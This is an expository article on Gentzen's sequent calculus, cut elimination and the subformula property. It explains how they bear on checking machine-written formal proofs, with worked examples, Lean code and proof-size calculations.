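# Cut-free sequent proofs as certificates for machine-written formal reasoning, and the limits of the subformula property

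## What are sequents, cuts and subformulas?

The sequent calculus is a system of rules for writing proofs in formal logic. The German logician Gerhard Gentzen published it in 1935, together with a theorem that any proof in pure logic can be rewritten without lemmas, which are intermediate results proved on the way to the goal. Every formula in the rewritten proof is a piece of the goal. "Pure logic" here means reasoning with "and", "or", "not", "if", "for all" and "there is", with no axioms about numbers or any other subject.

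The theorem matters in practice because language models now write far more formal proofs than people can read, so programs check them. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) puts OpenAI's library of machine-written mathematics at 524 projects and 26 million lines. Whether a program could check such a proof by looking only at pieces of the goal depends on how the rules of the calculus work.

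### Sequents and their rules

A formula is a statement written in logical symbols. Letters such as p, q and r stand for whole statements, → means "if … then", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", ∀x means "for all x" and ∃x means "there is an x". A sequent has the form Γ ⊢ Δ, where Γ and Δ are lists of formulas, and it means that if every formula in Γ holds, at least one formula in Δ holds. Commas therefore mean "and" on the left of ⊢ and "or" on the right.

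Let p be "the pump runs", q "the tank fills" and r "the alarm sounds". Then the sequent

p→q, p ⊢ q, r

reads aloud as "suppose that the tank fills if the pump runs, and suppose that the pump runs; then the tank fills or the alarm sounds." It is true whatever the three letters stand for. Either side may be empty. With nothing on the left there are no assumptions, so ⊢ A means that A holds outright. With nothing on the right, the assumptions contradict one another.

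A sequent is equivalent to a single formula with "and" between the items of Γ, "or" between the items of Δ, and "if … then" connecting the two groups. Gentzen (1969), in *Investigations into Logical Deduction*, the English edition of the 1935 paper, explained why a separate notation is still useful. Writing the assumptions into the formula adds an extra "and" and an extra "if" to every line, and these need their own rules. A sequent lists the assumptions separately, so the logical symbols appear only within the statements themselves.

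A proof in this calculus is a tree of sequents with the goal at the bottom. Each sequent follows by a rule from the one or two directly above it. These are the most important rules here. Γ, Δ, Σ and Π are any lists of formulas, and the order of formulas in a list doesn't matter.

| Rule | From | Infer |
|---|---|---|
| Initial sequent | nothing | A ⊢ A |
| Weakening | Γ ⊢ Δ | A, Γ ⊢ Δ, or Γ ⊢ Δ, A |
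| Contraction | A, A, Γ ⊢ Δ | A, Γ ⊢ Δ (likewise on the right) |
| → right | A, Γ ⊢ Δ, B | Γ ⊢ Δ, A→B |
| → left | Γ ⊢ Δ, A and B, Σ ⊢ Π | A→B, Γ, Σ ⊢ Δ, Π |
| ∀ right | Γ ⊢ Δ, A(b), with b absent from the conclusion | Γ ⊢ Δ, ∀x A(x) |
| ∀ left | A(t), Γ ⊢ Δ, for any term t | ∀x A(x), Γ ⊢ Δ |
| Cut | Γ ⊢ Δ, A and A, Σ ⊢ Π | Γ, Σ ⊢ Δ, Π |

Every logical symbol has a right rule for proving formulas with that symbol outermost and a left rule for using them. We prove "if A then B" by assuming A and deriving B. We use it by proving A in one branch and continuing with B as an assumption in the other. The left rule for ∀ lets us apply a statement about everything to a particular t, where t is any expression that names an object, such as 0 or y+1.

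The ∀ right rule lets us prove something for all x by proving it for an object b, provided the proof assumes nothing about b. Without this condition, we could derive P(b) ⊢ ∀x P(x) from the valid sequent P(b) ⊢ P(b), and so conclude that all numbers are even because one number is.

Weakening adds a formula that the proof has not needed so far. Contraction merges two copies of the same formula, which in practice lets a proof use an assumption twice. Textbooks state the rules slightly differently. For example, Buss's *Introduction to Proof Theory* gives both premises of a cut the same surrounding formulas, but with weakening and contraction this version proves the same sequents.

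The cut rule lets a proof use a lemma. One branch proves a formula A, and the other assumes A and continues the argument. The rule then joins the two branches and drops A, called the cut formula, from the conclusion.

### One theorem, three proofs

Take as the goal the statement that implications chain together:

(p→q)→((q→r)→(p→r))

Here is a proof, without cut, that if the pump fills the tank, then, if a full tank sets off the alarm, the pump sets off the alarm.

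| Line | Sequent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p ⊢ p | initial sequent |
| 2 | q ⊢ q | initial sequent |
| 3 | r ⊢ r | initial sequent |
| 4 | q→r, q ⊢ r | → left, from 2 and 3 |
| 5 | p→q, q→r, p ⊢ r | → left, from 1 and 4 |
| 6 | p→q, q→r ⊢ p→r | → right, from 5 |
| 7 | p→q ⊢ (q→r)→(p→r) | → right, from 6 |
| 8 | ⊢ (p→q)→((q→r)→(p→r)) | → right, from 7 |

Only line 5 needs explanation. It applies the → left rule, which requires a proof of p (line 1) and a proof that may assume q (line 4). The conclusion replaces the assumption q with the assumptions p→q and p.

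Most people would argue a little differently. They would first show that the tank fills, and then use that fact to show that the alarm sounds. This makes q a lemma, and lines 4 to 6 of the proof become:

| Line | Sequent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | p→q, p ⊢ q | → left, from 1 and 2 |
| 5 | q→r, q ⊢ r | → left, from 2 and 3 |
| 6 | p→q, q→r, p ⊢ r | cut on q, from 4 and 5 |

Three uses of → right then finish the proof as before. The new proof is one line longer, but it still has the subformula property because q is a subformula of the goal. Logicians call such a cut analytic.

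Nothing in the cut rule requires such restraint, though. The formula A may be anything at all. Let s be "the moon is full", a statement that has no connection with pumps, write G for the goal, and continue the first proof from its line 8:

| Line | Sequent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | s ⊢ s | initial sequent |
| 10 | ⊢ s, ¬s | ¬ right, from 9 |
| 11 | ⊢ s, s∨¬s | ∨ right, from 10 |
| 12 | ⊢ s∨¬s, s∨¬s | ∨ right, from 11 |
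| 13 | ⊢ s∨¬s | contraction, from 12 |
| 14 | s∨¬s ⊢ G | weakening, from 8 |
| 15 | ⊢ G | cut on s∨¬s, from 13 and 14 |

The ¬ right rule moves a formula from left to right and negates it; the ∨ right rule turns either A or B into A∨B. Lines 9 to 13 follow Gentzen's derivation of the law of excluded middle, that either a statement or its negation is true. The detour is correct but pointless, because line 8 had already reached the goal. A reader who sees only line 15 can't tell that the proof involved the moon.

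### What the theorem guarantees

A subformula of a formula is any formula that turns up while one builds it from its smallest parts, the whole included. The goal above has eight:

- p
- q
- r
- p→q
- q→r
- p→r
- (q→r)→(p→r)
- (p→q)→((q→r)→(p→r))

The first proof contains all eight formulas and no others. The second proof, which has a cut on q, also contains only formulas on the list. The third contains s, ¬s and s∨¬s, which are not on the list.

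Gentzen's *Hauptsatz* ("main theorem"), usually called the cut-elimination theorem in English, states that one can transform any proof in the calculus into a cut-free proof of the same final sequent. It holds for both classical logic and intuitionistic logic, which lacks the law of excluded middle. The only difference between the two in Gentzen's calculus is that intuitionistic proofs may have at most one formula on the right of ⊢, a restriction that lines 10 to 12 above do not meet. The transformation replaces each cut with cuts on smaller formulas until none remain, which can make the proof enormously longer.

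Gentzen derived the subformula property as a corollary of the theorem: in a cut-free proof, every formula is a subformula of some formula in the final sequent. To see why, read each row of the table of rules from right to left, which corresponds to climbing the tree from the goal. The → right rule splits A→B into A and B. The → left rule does the same but puts the two parts in different branches. The ∀ rules remove a quantifier and replace x with a term or a variable. Climbing past a weakening removes a formula, and climbing past a contraction duplicates one. Initial sequents end the branch. So every formula higher in the tree is a subformula of one lower down. Cut is the exception, because the formula A appears in both premises and need not be a subformula of anything in the conclusion.

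A proof without cuts has the subformula property, but a proof with cuts can have it too, as the proof with the cut on q does. A cut breaks the property only when the cut formula is not a subformula of any formula in the sequent being proved.

Gentzen wrote that a cut-free proof "is not roundabout". He illustrated this with the theorem that if there is no x with F(x), then F(y) fails for every y. He first derived it with a cut on ∃x F(x), joining "F(a) ⊢ ∃x F(x)" to a sequent with both ∃x F(x) and ¬∃x F(x) on the left. He then derived it without the cut by applying the ¬ left rule directly to "F(a) ⊢ ∃x F(x)", which gives "¬∃x F(x), F(a) ⊢" in one step. The cut formula in the first derivation was part of the goal, like q in the pump example.

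The corollary implies that pure logic is consistent. If it were inconsistent, the calculus would prove the empty sequent, ⊢ with nothing on either side. Every rule except cut leaves at least one formula in its conclusion, so the empty sequent has no cut-free proof and therefore, by the theorem, no proof at all.

### Subformulas under "for all"

When a goal contains quantifiers, some of its subformulas may not appear in its text. The subformulas of ∀x P(x) include every instance of P(x), such as P(0), P(1) and P(y+7). Gentzen's definition also includes instances, but his system allowed only variables to be substituted for x. Buss allows any term of the language, so if the language can name infinitely many objects, a goal as short as ∀x P(x) has infinitely many subformulas.

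A small case shows how the instances come in. Suppose that P passes from each number to the next, and that P holds of 0. Then it holds of 2:

∀x (P(x)→P(x+1)), P(0) ⊢ P(2)

Write 1 for 0+1 and 2 for 0+1+1. A cut-free proof starts from the initial sequents for P(0), P(1) and P(2), and two uses of → left give

P(0)→P(1), P(1)→P(2), P(0) ⊢ P(2)

just as lines 4 and 5 did for the pump. The ∀ left rule, used twice, turns each of the two implications into the same formula ∀x (P(x)→P(x+1)), and contraction merges the copies. The formula P(1) occurs in this proof and stands nowhere in the goal as written. It counts as a subformula because it is an instance of one of the goal's parts. Aryal states the property with the same allowance: subformulas "up to the substitution instances introduced by quantifier rules".

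### Checking a proof and finding one

A rule like this can help with two different jobs, which are easy to confuse. One is checking a proof that is already written out in full. To check line 5 of the eight-line proof, the checker compares lines 1 and 4 with the premises of → left, and line 5 with the conclusion, then checks the other lines the same way. The checker doesn't have to invent anything, and the cut in line 15 of the third proof is just one more pattern to compare.

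A person or program searching for a proof starts with only the goal, at the bottom, and must choose at each step which formula to take apart. For a ∀ on the left, they must also choose a term, and the goal may give no reason to pick 1 rather than 7. If cut is available, they can also choose at any step to prove a lemma first, and the lemma could be any formula in the language. Buss therefore treats proof search, the study of the best methods for finding proofs, as a separate field from the study of how long the shortest proofs are.

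The software that people and language models use for formal mathematics does two jobs, which Lean's textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, describes as helping the user to construct a proof and verifying that the result is correct.

### Proofs as programs, and lemmas in Lean

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks a user's proof of a theorem stated in a formal language. It represents proofs as programs. In a programming language, an expression's type specifies what kind of data it yields. Lean represents a proposition as a type, and a proof of the proposition as an expression of that type. A proof of A→B, for example, is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. Lean checks a proof by checking that the expression has the type that represents the proposition.

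Users seldom write the full expression themselves. They write tactics, which are commands such as "rewrite with this equation" or "split into cases", and Lean uses these to build a fully explicit expression called the proof term. A small component called the kernel then checks the proof term. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel does nothing else, so a faulty tactic may fail to produce a proof but cannot make the kernel accept a wrong one. The manual of Rocq, another widely used proof assistant, describes the same separation and calls it the de Bruijn criterion, which requires the part that everybody has to trust to be small and separate from the rest.

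Lemmas inside a Lean proof usually enter through the keyword `have`. Aryal illustrates it with a theorem about natural numbers: if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c+1. In a slightly more compact notation:

```
example (a b c : Nat) (hab : a ≤ b) (hbc : b ≤ c) : a ≤ c + 1 :=
  have h : a ≤ c := Nat.le_trans hab hbc
  Nat.le_succ_of_le h
```

The first line states the theorem and names its two assumptions, `hab` and `hbc`. The second proves the intermediate claim a ≤ c using a library theorem, the transitivity of ≤, and names the proof `h`. The third uses `h` and another library theorem, that a number at most c is also at most c+1.

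In sequent form, the second line proves a ≤ b, b ≤ c ⊢ a ≤ c, and the third proves a ≤ c ⊢ a ≤ c+1. The cut rule combines them to prove a ≤ b, b ≤ c ⊢ a ≤ c+1. The cut formula, a ≤ c, does not appear in the resulting sequent. Every `have h : A := p` is likewise a cut on A, where p is the proof of A and whatever follows may assume A under the name h.

The correspondence shows in the proof term as well. Lean's textbook gives the translation of `have` as a function applied at once to an argument, here

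```
(fun h : a ≤ c => Nat.le_succ_of_le h) (Nat.le_trans hab hbc)
```

The function is the branch that assumes the lemma, and the argument is the branch that proves it. Lean has since changed how it stores such terms. The notes for version 4.22.0 (Lean, 2025) describe `have` as a special kind of `let`, the construct that names a value, but the part after the `have` must also make sense as a function of h. Inside that part, h is opaque, so the proof can use the fact that a ≤ c but not the details of how it was proved. The same is true of the lemma in the second branch of a cut, so the logic is unchanged. Aryal counts all these ways of writing a lemma as cuts.

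To eliminate the cut, put the proof of the lemma in the place where the lemma's name stood:

```
Nat.le_succ_of_le (Nat.le_trans hab hbc)
```

The proof no longer has the `have`, but the expression in brackets still proves a ≤ c. The formula a ≤ c is not a subformula of the sequent a ≤ b, b ≤ c ⊢ a ≤ c+1, whose three formulas contain no smaller formulas. This does not contradict Gentzen's result, because the proof also uses two library theorems about numbers, which are not part of pure logic or of the sequent. If we add them to the left of the sequent as assumptions, each beginning with "for all", a ≤ c becomes an instance of part of the sequent.

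## Can a verifier check a proof by looking only at subformulas of the goal?

A verifier can't check a proof by testing only whether every formula in it is a subformula of the goal. In the pump example, such a verifier would accept the sequent p ⊢ q, because p and q are among the eight subformulas of the goal, (p→q)→((q→r)→(p→r)). But p ⊢ q means that if the pump runs, the tank fills, and logic alone can't guarantee that, since the pump may run while the tank stays empty.

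The same checker would accept this "proof" of p→q:

| Line | Sequent | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p ⊢ q | initial sequent |
| 2 | ⊢ p→q | → right, from 1 |

Line 2 follows correctly from line 1, and p, q and p→q are all subformulas of the goal. The only fault is that line 1 is not an initial sequent, because it has different formulas on its two sides. A test that checks only for subformulas of the goal would accept any formula A, because the one-line document ⊢ A contains only A, which is a subformula of itself.

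Language models do make errors of this kind. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on writing and checking proofs in a very simple formal language. On one task of 400 propositional problems, most with no more than three letters, GPT-4.1 scored 35% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%; both models date from 2025. Models often wrote a proof with a wrong step, then rejected the same step when given it alone. A vocabulary test can't catch a wrong step that uses only formulas from the problem.

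### The checking algorithm

A certificate for a sequent proof can be a numbered list, like the proofs in the tables above. Each line gives a sequent, the name of a rule and the numbers of the lines that serve as premises. It can also point out which formulas play the parts of A and B in the rule. The checker goes through the list from the top and does the following at each line:

1. Confirm that the premises come earlier in the list and that there are as many of them as the rule needs. An initial sequent has no premises, so the checker only confirms that the same formula stands on both sides.
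2. Match the premises against the rule, to find out what A, B and the lists Γ, Δ, Σ and Π stand for.
3. Put these into the rule's conclusion and compare the result with the sequent on the line, ignoring the order of formulas.
4. If anything differs, reject the certificate and report the line.

After the last line, the checker confirms that the final sequent is the goal.

Here is the matching for two lines from the pump example, line 5 of the eight-line proof without cut and line 6 of the proof that uses q as a lemma.

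| | → left | Cut |
|---|---|---|
| One premise | p ⊢ p | p→q, p ⊢ q |
| Other premise | q→r, q ⊢ r | q→r, q ⊢ r |
| A | p | q |
| B | q | none |
| Γ | p | p→q, p |
| Δ | empty | empty |
| Σ | q→r | q→r |
| Π | r | r |
| Conclusion | p→q, p, q→r ⊢ r | p→q, p, q→r ⊢ r |

The two rules happen to give the same conclusion, and in both cases it agrees with the line in the proof.

The requirement that premises come earlier may look like a formality, but without it a certificate could argue in a circle:

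| Line | Sequent | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⊢ p | contraction, from 2 |
| 2 | ⊢ p, p | weakening, from 1 |

Each line follows correctly from the other, and together they "prove" that the pump is running.

Recent checkers work this way. *Keel* (2026) describes one for small programs that users load into an operating system's kernel. Each step in its certificates consists of a rule, the numbers of earlier steps and some parameters, and the checker runs a separate procedure for each rule.

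Because the checker goes through a proof line by line, it can also report the first line that fails. The experiment in *Case study* (2026) relied on this. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote formal proofs of lemmas used in proving that √2 is irrational, and the checker LPTP tested them. When a proof failed, the experimenters sent the first incorrect step back to Claude, which tried again. They say that being able to locate the error made the method workable.

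### Cuts are as easy to check as other rules

Cut might seem harder to check than the other rules because the checker can't read the cut formula off the conclusion. In a use of → left, the conclusion contains A→B, so the checker can read off both A and B. Buss (1998), in *An Introduction to Proof Theory*, calls such a formula the principal formula of the step, and cut is the only rule that has none.

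But the certificate also contains the premises. In the proof that mentions the moon, line 15 is a cut from the sequents ⊢ s∨¬s and s∨¬s ⊢ G. The checker finds s∨¬s on the right of one and on the left of the other, removes both copies and gets ⊢ G, regardless of how s relates to G.

The choice of lemma also does not affect whether the step is correct. Suppose both premises of a cut are valid, and take any situation in which everything in Γ and Σ holds. If A is true, the premise A, Σ ⊢ Π guarantees that something in Π holds. If A is false, the premise Γ ⊢ Δ, A guarantees that something in Δ holds. Either way, the conclusion Γ, Σ ⊢ Δ, Π is true. This argument works for every formula A, so once someone has verified it, the checker never has to repeat it.

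The other rules need similar arguments, and a program can sometimes supply them. *Certify What You Plant* (2026) uses the automatic solver Z3 to prove each of 137 rules, across nine logics, correct for all its instances. A separate program then checked 540 certificates step by step and accepted them all. It also caught every deliberate corruption that made a certificate invalid.

A certificate can be checked in polynomial time, which means that a fixed power of its length bounds the number of steps. Let N be the number of symbols in the certificate, which therefore has at most N lines. A crude checker could compare every formula that the rule produces with every formula on the line, symbol by symbol. At worst, this takes about N² comparisons for one line and about N³ for the whole certificate, so doubling the certificate's length multiplies the bound by eight. Better bookkeeping is much faster.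 With a truth table, by contrast, each extra letter in the formula doubles the number of rows.

This estimate is the same whether or not the certificate contains cuts, but removing the cuts can change N and sometimes makes it far larger.

### Proof systems as fast verifiers

The standard definition of a propositional proof system requires proofs to be fast to check. *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems* (Cook and Reckhow, 1979) defines a proof system as a function f, computable in polynomial time, that takes any string of symbols as input and has exactly the tautologies as its outputs. Tautologies are the propositional formulas that are true whatever their letters stand for. If f(w) = A, then w is a proof of A.

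For the sequent calculus, f could run the algorithm above and output the formula that the certificate proves. Because f must also have an output for strings that are not proofs, Cook and Reckhow map them all to one fixed tautology, say p∨¬p. Each such string then counts as a proof of p∨¬p, which is harmless because p∨¬p is true.

Krajíček's *The Cook-Reckhow definition* also gives an equivalent version that looks more like a checker. It replaces the function with a test P(A, w) computable in polynomial time. A formula A must be a tautology exactly when some string w passes the test.

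Neither version involves subformulas, and many systems that satisfy the definition lack the subformula property. In a typical textbook system, the main rule is modus ponens, which infers B from A and A→B. A can be any formula and, like a cut formula, need not appear in the conclusion.

Some of Krajíček's examples do not use logical formulas in their proofs. With 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", the formula p∨¬q∨r becomes the equation (1−p)·q·(1−r) = 0, which holds exactly when p is 1, q is 0 or r is 1. To prove a formula, we can turn its negation into equations like this one and derive the impossible equation 1 = 0. A program can check the algebra line by line, even though the proof consists of polynomials and contains no subformulas of the goal.

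The definition also sets no limit on the length of w. Cook and Reckhow asked whether any conventional system has, for every tautology, a proof of length polynomial in the tautology's length. They conjectured that none does.

### What the subformula property adds

Local rules make a proof checkable, while the subformula property limits which formulas may appear in it. In *A foundational approach to proof certificates*, Miller (2013) draws a related contrast. He remarks that the traditional proof, a list in which each formula is an axiom or follows from earlier ones, gives us trust but has little structure. A cut-free sequent proof has more structure, which a checker can use.

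To begin with, the certificate doesn't have to write out any formulas. Number the subformulas of the pump goal from 1 to 8:

| Number | Subformula | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | |
| 2 | q | |
| 3 | r | |
| 4 | p→q | 1, 2 |
| 5 | q→r | 2, 3 |
| 6 | p→r | 1, 3 |
| 7 | (q→r)→(p→r) | 5, 6 |
| 8 | the goal | 4, 7 |

Line 5 of the cut-free proof, p→q, q→r, p ⊢ r, becomes 4, 5, 1 ⊢ 3, and line 6 becomes 4, 5 ⊢ 6. To check that line 6 follows by → right, the checker looks up formula 6, finds that its parts are 1 and 3, and confirms that line 5 has 1 on the left and 3 on the right. The checker builds the table of subformulas itself by reading the goal once, and the table is never longer than the goal because the goal has at most one subformula for each letter and connective in it.

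A certificate with arbitrary lemmas can also use numbers to refer to formulas. The certificates in *Keel*, for example, store their terms in a shared pool and refer to them there. But such a certificate has to include the lemmas' formulas, because the checker can't construct them from the goal.

If a certificate refers to formulas only by their numbers in the goal's table, it cannot contain foreign vocabulary. If it writes its formulas out, the checker can look for foreign ones before it tests any rules. The checker would reject the moon proof at line 9, where s first appears. That proof is correct, so the rejection shows only that it is not in the agreed format. The proof with the cut on q would pass this check because its lemma, q, is a subformula of the goal.

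We can make the test stricter for cut-free proofs by also asking which side of ⊢ each formula is on. Climbing past → right moves A to the left and leaves B on the right. Climbing past → left moves A to the right and leaves B on the left. A formula's place in the goal therefore determines where it can appear. In the pump example:

- p→q and q→r can appear only on the left.
- p→r, (q→r)→(p→r) and the whole goal can appear only on the right.
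- p, q and r can appear on either side, because each of them occurs twice in the goal, in opposite roles.

A checker could reject any sequent with p→r on the left. But p ⊢ q passes this stricter test as well.

The subformula property also limits how many different sequents a proof can contain. We can treat each side of a sequent as a set, so that repeated copies don't count. Aryal does this with assumptions, which makes a separate contraction rule unnecessary. When both sides are sets, each subformula is on the left only, the right only, both sides or neither, so n subformulas allow at most 4ⁿ sequents. The pump goal has eight subformulas, which gives a limit of 4⁸ = 65,536. Only five of them can appear on the left and six on the right, which lowers the limit to 2⁵ × 2⁶ = 2,048.

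A proof in shared form stores each repeated part only once, so a cut-free proof of the pump goal never needs more than 2,048 different lines, and the actual proof has eight. The bound soon becomes too large to be useful for larger goals, since 4²⁰ is more than a trillion. With unrestricted cuts, there is no bound of this kind, because infinitely many formulas could serve as lemmas.

### Rebuilding steps that the certificate leaves out

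Suppose we delete line 4, q→r, q ⊢ r, from the eight-line proof. Line 5 still names the → left rule, the formula p→q and the premise p ⊢ p. From these, the checker can work out that the missing premise must have q and q→r on the left and r on the right. It still has to prove this sequent, but the only formula left to take apart is q→r, which gives the initial sequents q ⊢ q and r ⊢ r.

If a certificate omits both premises of the cut on q, the checker cannot tell from the conclusion, p→q, q→r, p ⊢ r, which lemma the proof used. It has at most eight formulas to try if the format allows only analytic cuts, where the cut formula must be a subformula of the conclusion. If the format allows any cut, the checker might also have to consider formulas unrelated to the conclusion.

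Miller's *A proposal for broad spectrum proof certificates* lets certificates leave out parts that a bounded search can restore. Shorter certificates can take longer to check. In propositional logic, one short instruction can serve as a certificate for every tautology: break every formula down to propositional letters and their negations, then look in each branch for a letter together with its negation. The checker may then need exponential time, because it has to construct the proof itself.

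Miller's example is (¬p∨C)∨p, where C is a huge formula. The general instruction would make the checker work through all of C, but a certificate that picks out ¬p and p lets the checker ignore C.

### Extra checks for "for all" and "there is"

For proofs with quantifiers, the same algorithm must also check substitutions. When a proof applies a universal statement to a term t, the checker must confirm that t has replaced every occurrence of the quantified variable. For example, ∀x (P(x)→P(x+1)) yields P(0)→P(0+1) but not P(0)→P(1+1). P(0) is an instance of P(x) and P(1+1) is an instance of P(x+1), but the first substitutes 0 for x and the second substitutes 1. Accepting this formula would let a proof go directly from P(0) to P(2).

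Even a complete replacement can be wrong. The statement ∀x ∃y (y > x) means that for every number there is a larger one. If we replace x with y, we get ∃y (y > y), which means that some number is larger than itself. The quantifier ∃y now binds the new y, which logicians call capture. Aryal's rules forbid capture, and Buss prevents it by using different letters for bound and free variables.

Using separate letters for free and bound variables also matters for cut elimination. Buss points out that without this precaution, the valid sequent P(x,y) ⊢ ∃y ∃x P(y,x) would have no cut-free proof. To prove it directly, we would have to substitute x for y in ∃x P(y,x), and the quantifier would capture the new x.

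The checker must also enforce the freshness condition of the ∀ right rule, which requires that b not appear in the conclusion. The earlier inference from P(b) ⊢ P(b) to P(b) ⊢ ∀x P(x) uses only subformulas, and its only error is that b still appears on the left. The checker therefore has to read the entire conclusion, not just the formula with the quantifier. *SeCaV* (From, Jacobsen and Villadsen, 2021) describes a first-order sequent checker built inside the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, where users can click on a condition like this one to see its exact definition.

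These extra comparisons do not make checking slow. Cook and Reckhow remark that verifying a proof takes polynomial time in any reasonable logical theory, including set theory. *LISA* (Guilloud, Gambhir and Kunčak, 2023) describes a working proof assistant for first-order logic and set theory whose kernel checks proofs in polynomial time. The kernel also lets a proof use earlier theorems without expanding their proofs, so users can keep their lemmas.

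The subformula property becomes less useful, however. A number from the goal's table no longer identifies a formula by itself, so the certificate must also state which terms replace the variables. The limit of 4ⁿ sequents also fails, because a single subformula such as P(x) can have infinitely many instances. The test for foreign vocabulary becomes weaker, because it must accept instances that do not appear in the goal, such as P(1) in the earlier proof of P(2).

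## How much longer does a proof become without its lemmas?

Removing the lemmas from a proof can shorten it or make it too long to write down. The outcome depends on how often the proof uses each lemma and how complicated the lemmas are.

### Removing a cut step by step

The procedure starts with a cut that has no other cut above it. *The Logic Notes* describes pushing this cut upwards past one rule after another until it reaches the top of the tree, where it disappears. Each step depends on the rule directly above the cut.

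Often that rule does not touch the lemma. The pump proof that uses q as a lemma has a cut between p→q, p ⊢ q and q→r, q ⊢ r. The first of these sequents follows by → left from p ⊢ p and q ⊢ q, and that step leaves the q on the right alone. We can therefore do the cut first and → left afterwards:

| Line | Sequent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | q→r, q ⊢ r | cut on q, from q ⊢ q and q→r, q ⊢ r |
| 2 | p→q, q→r, p ⊢ r | → left, from p ⊢ p and 1 |

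One premise of the cut is now an initial sequent, and the other is the same as the conclusion, so we can delete the cut. This leaves the eight-line proof without cut.

At some point the cut may reach the rules that prove and use the lemma itself. Suppose the lemma is A→B. One branch proves it by → right from A, Γ ⊢ Δ, B. The other uses it by → left, from Σ ⊢ Π, A and B, Θ ⊢ Λ. Two cuts on smaller formulas give the same result as the cut on A→B:

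| Line | Sequent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Σ, Γ ⊢ Π, Δ, B | cut on A, from Σ ⊢ Π, A and A, Γ ⊢ Δ, B |
| 2 | Σ, Γ, Θ ⊢ Π, Δ, Λ | cut on B, from 1 and B, Θ ⊢ Λ |

The new proof establishes A, argues from A to B, and continues from B, instead of proving "if A then B" and applying it to A. We treat a lemma ∀x A(x) similarly. One branch proves A(b) for an arbitrary b and the other uses A(t), so we replace b with t throughout the first branch and cut on A(t).

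None of these steps copies anything. Copying starts when the second branch has used the lemma twice, so that a contraction turns A, A, Σ ⊢ Π into A, Σ ⊢ Π just before the cut. To move the cut above the contraction, we have to cut twice:

| Line | Sequent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, Γ, Σ ⊢ Δ, Π | cut on A, from Γ ⊢ Δ, A and A, A, Σ ⊢ Π |
| 2 | Γ, Γ, Σ ⊢ Δ, Δ, Π | cut on A, from Γ ⊢ Δ, A and 1 |
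| 3 | Γ, Σ ⊢ Δ, Π | contractions, from 2 |

Both cuts have Γ ⊢ Δ, A as a premise, so in tree form the whole proof of the lemma now appears twice.

Weakening has the opposite effect. In the proof about the moon, s∨¬s entered the second branch by weakening, so nothing there depended on it. Removing the cut deletes the proof of s∨¬s and leaves line 8. Aryal similarly sorts lemmas in Lean proofs by how many times they are used. Removing an unused lemma deletes its proof, removing a lemma with one use moves its proof to the place that uses it, and removing a lemma with several uses copies its proof to each of those places.

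One cut can turn into two, so it isn't obvious that the procedure ever stops. Aryal proves that it does by giving each cut a pair of numbers. The first is the rank of the cut formula. Letters have rank 0, and each connective or quantifier adds 1 to the highest rank among its parts, so p→q has rank 1 and the whole pump goal has rank 3. The second is the sum of the heights of the two branches above the cut.

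We compare ranks first, and heights only if the ranks are equal, as in alphabetical order. Moving a cut upwards keeps the rank and lowers the heights. Replacing a cut on A→B with cuts on A and B lowers the rank, though it may make the branches taller. A(t) also has a lower rank than ∀x A(x), however long the term t is. The heights can fall only finitely many times before the rank has to fall, and the rank can't go below 0.

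Contraction needs special treatment because the second cut in the last table is still on A, and one of its branches, produced by the first cut, may be taller than before. Aryal avoids the problem by treating the assumptions as a set, which needs no contraction. Gentzen replaced cut with a rule called mix, which removes all copies of A from a sequent at once. With either method, if two separate steps higher up use A, each still needs its own copy of the proof of A.

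### Thirty small lemmas

A proof might consist of a chain of 30 lemmas, the last of which is the goal. Each lemma takes 5 steps to prove, and each after the first uses the previous one twice. With cuts, the proof takes 30 × 5 = 150 steps, not counting the cuts themselves.

Now remove the cuts and write the proof in tree form. The proof of lemma 30 appears once, that of lemma 29 twice, that of lemma 28 four times, and that of lemma 1 appears 2²⁹ = 536,870,912 times. The total is

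5 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2²⁹) = 5 × (2³⁰ − 1) = 5,368,709,115 steps.

A checker that handles a million steps per second would take about an hour and a half, and with 60 lemmas it would take more than 180,000 years.

The copies are identical, however, so the proof needs to store only 150 steps if each repeated part is stored once. Aryal uses the same idea, called hash-consing, to calculate the size of cut-free proofs without building them, including some from Lean's main library that would grow by a factor of 2³⁰⁰ or more. Copying also matters for machine learning. *Exponential Sample Complexity Separation between Flat and Hierarchical Agentic Theorem Provers* (Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato, 2026) shows that it can raise the number of example proofs needed to guarantee a prover's success.

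Even without quantifiers, sharing doesn't in general prevent cut elimination from making a proof much longer. *Cut Elimination In Situ* (Buss 2013) gives a method for propositional logic that strips an outer layer of "or"s, or of "and"s, from all the lemmas at once. If the result is written in shared form, it has at most twice as many lines. But the method starts from a proof in tree form, so before stripping the next layer we would have to copy out each shared part everywhere it is used.

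### When the copies differ

With quantifiers, the copies may not be identical. An earlier example derived P(2) from P(0) and ∀x (P(x)→P(x+1)). Suppose the goal is P(2³⁰) instead. We could apply the assumption more than a billion times, but it is much quicker to prove a series of lemmas:

- ∀x (P(x)→P(x+2))
- ∀x (P(x)→P(x+4))
- ∀x (P(x)→P(x+8))

and so on. Each follows by applying the previous one twice. To get from x to x+8, for instance, we apply the second lemma to x and then to x+4. After 29 lemmas, two applications of the last one lead from P(0) to P(2³⁰). Ebner (2018), in *Fast Cut-Elimination using Proof Terms*, uses this family of proofs as a test case.

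Cut elimination again makes two copies of each lemma's proof, but now it puts a different term into each. At the end, the copies use P(0)→P(1), P(1)→P(2), P(2)→P(3) and so on. These formulas are different, so each needs its own line even in shared form.

Every cut-free proof needs all 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 implications. Suppose a proof left out P(6)→P(7), for example, and let P be true of the numbers from 0 to 6 and false of all others. Then P(0) and every implication the proof uses would be true, but P(2³⁰) would be false, so the proof would be invalid.

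*Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (2014) states that, for formulas of a simple form, a cut-free proof with a given number of quantifier steps exists exactly when that many instances are enough to prove the goal by propositional logic alone. Such a collection of instances, joined by "or", is called a Herbrand disjunction.

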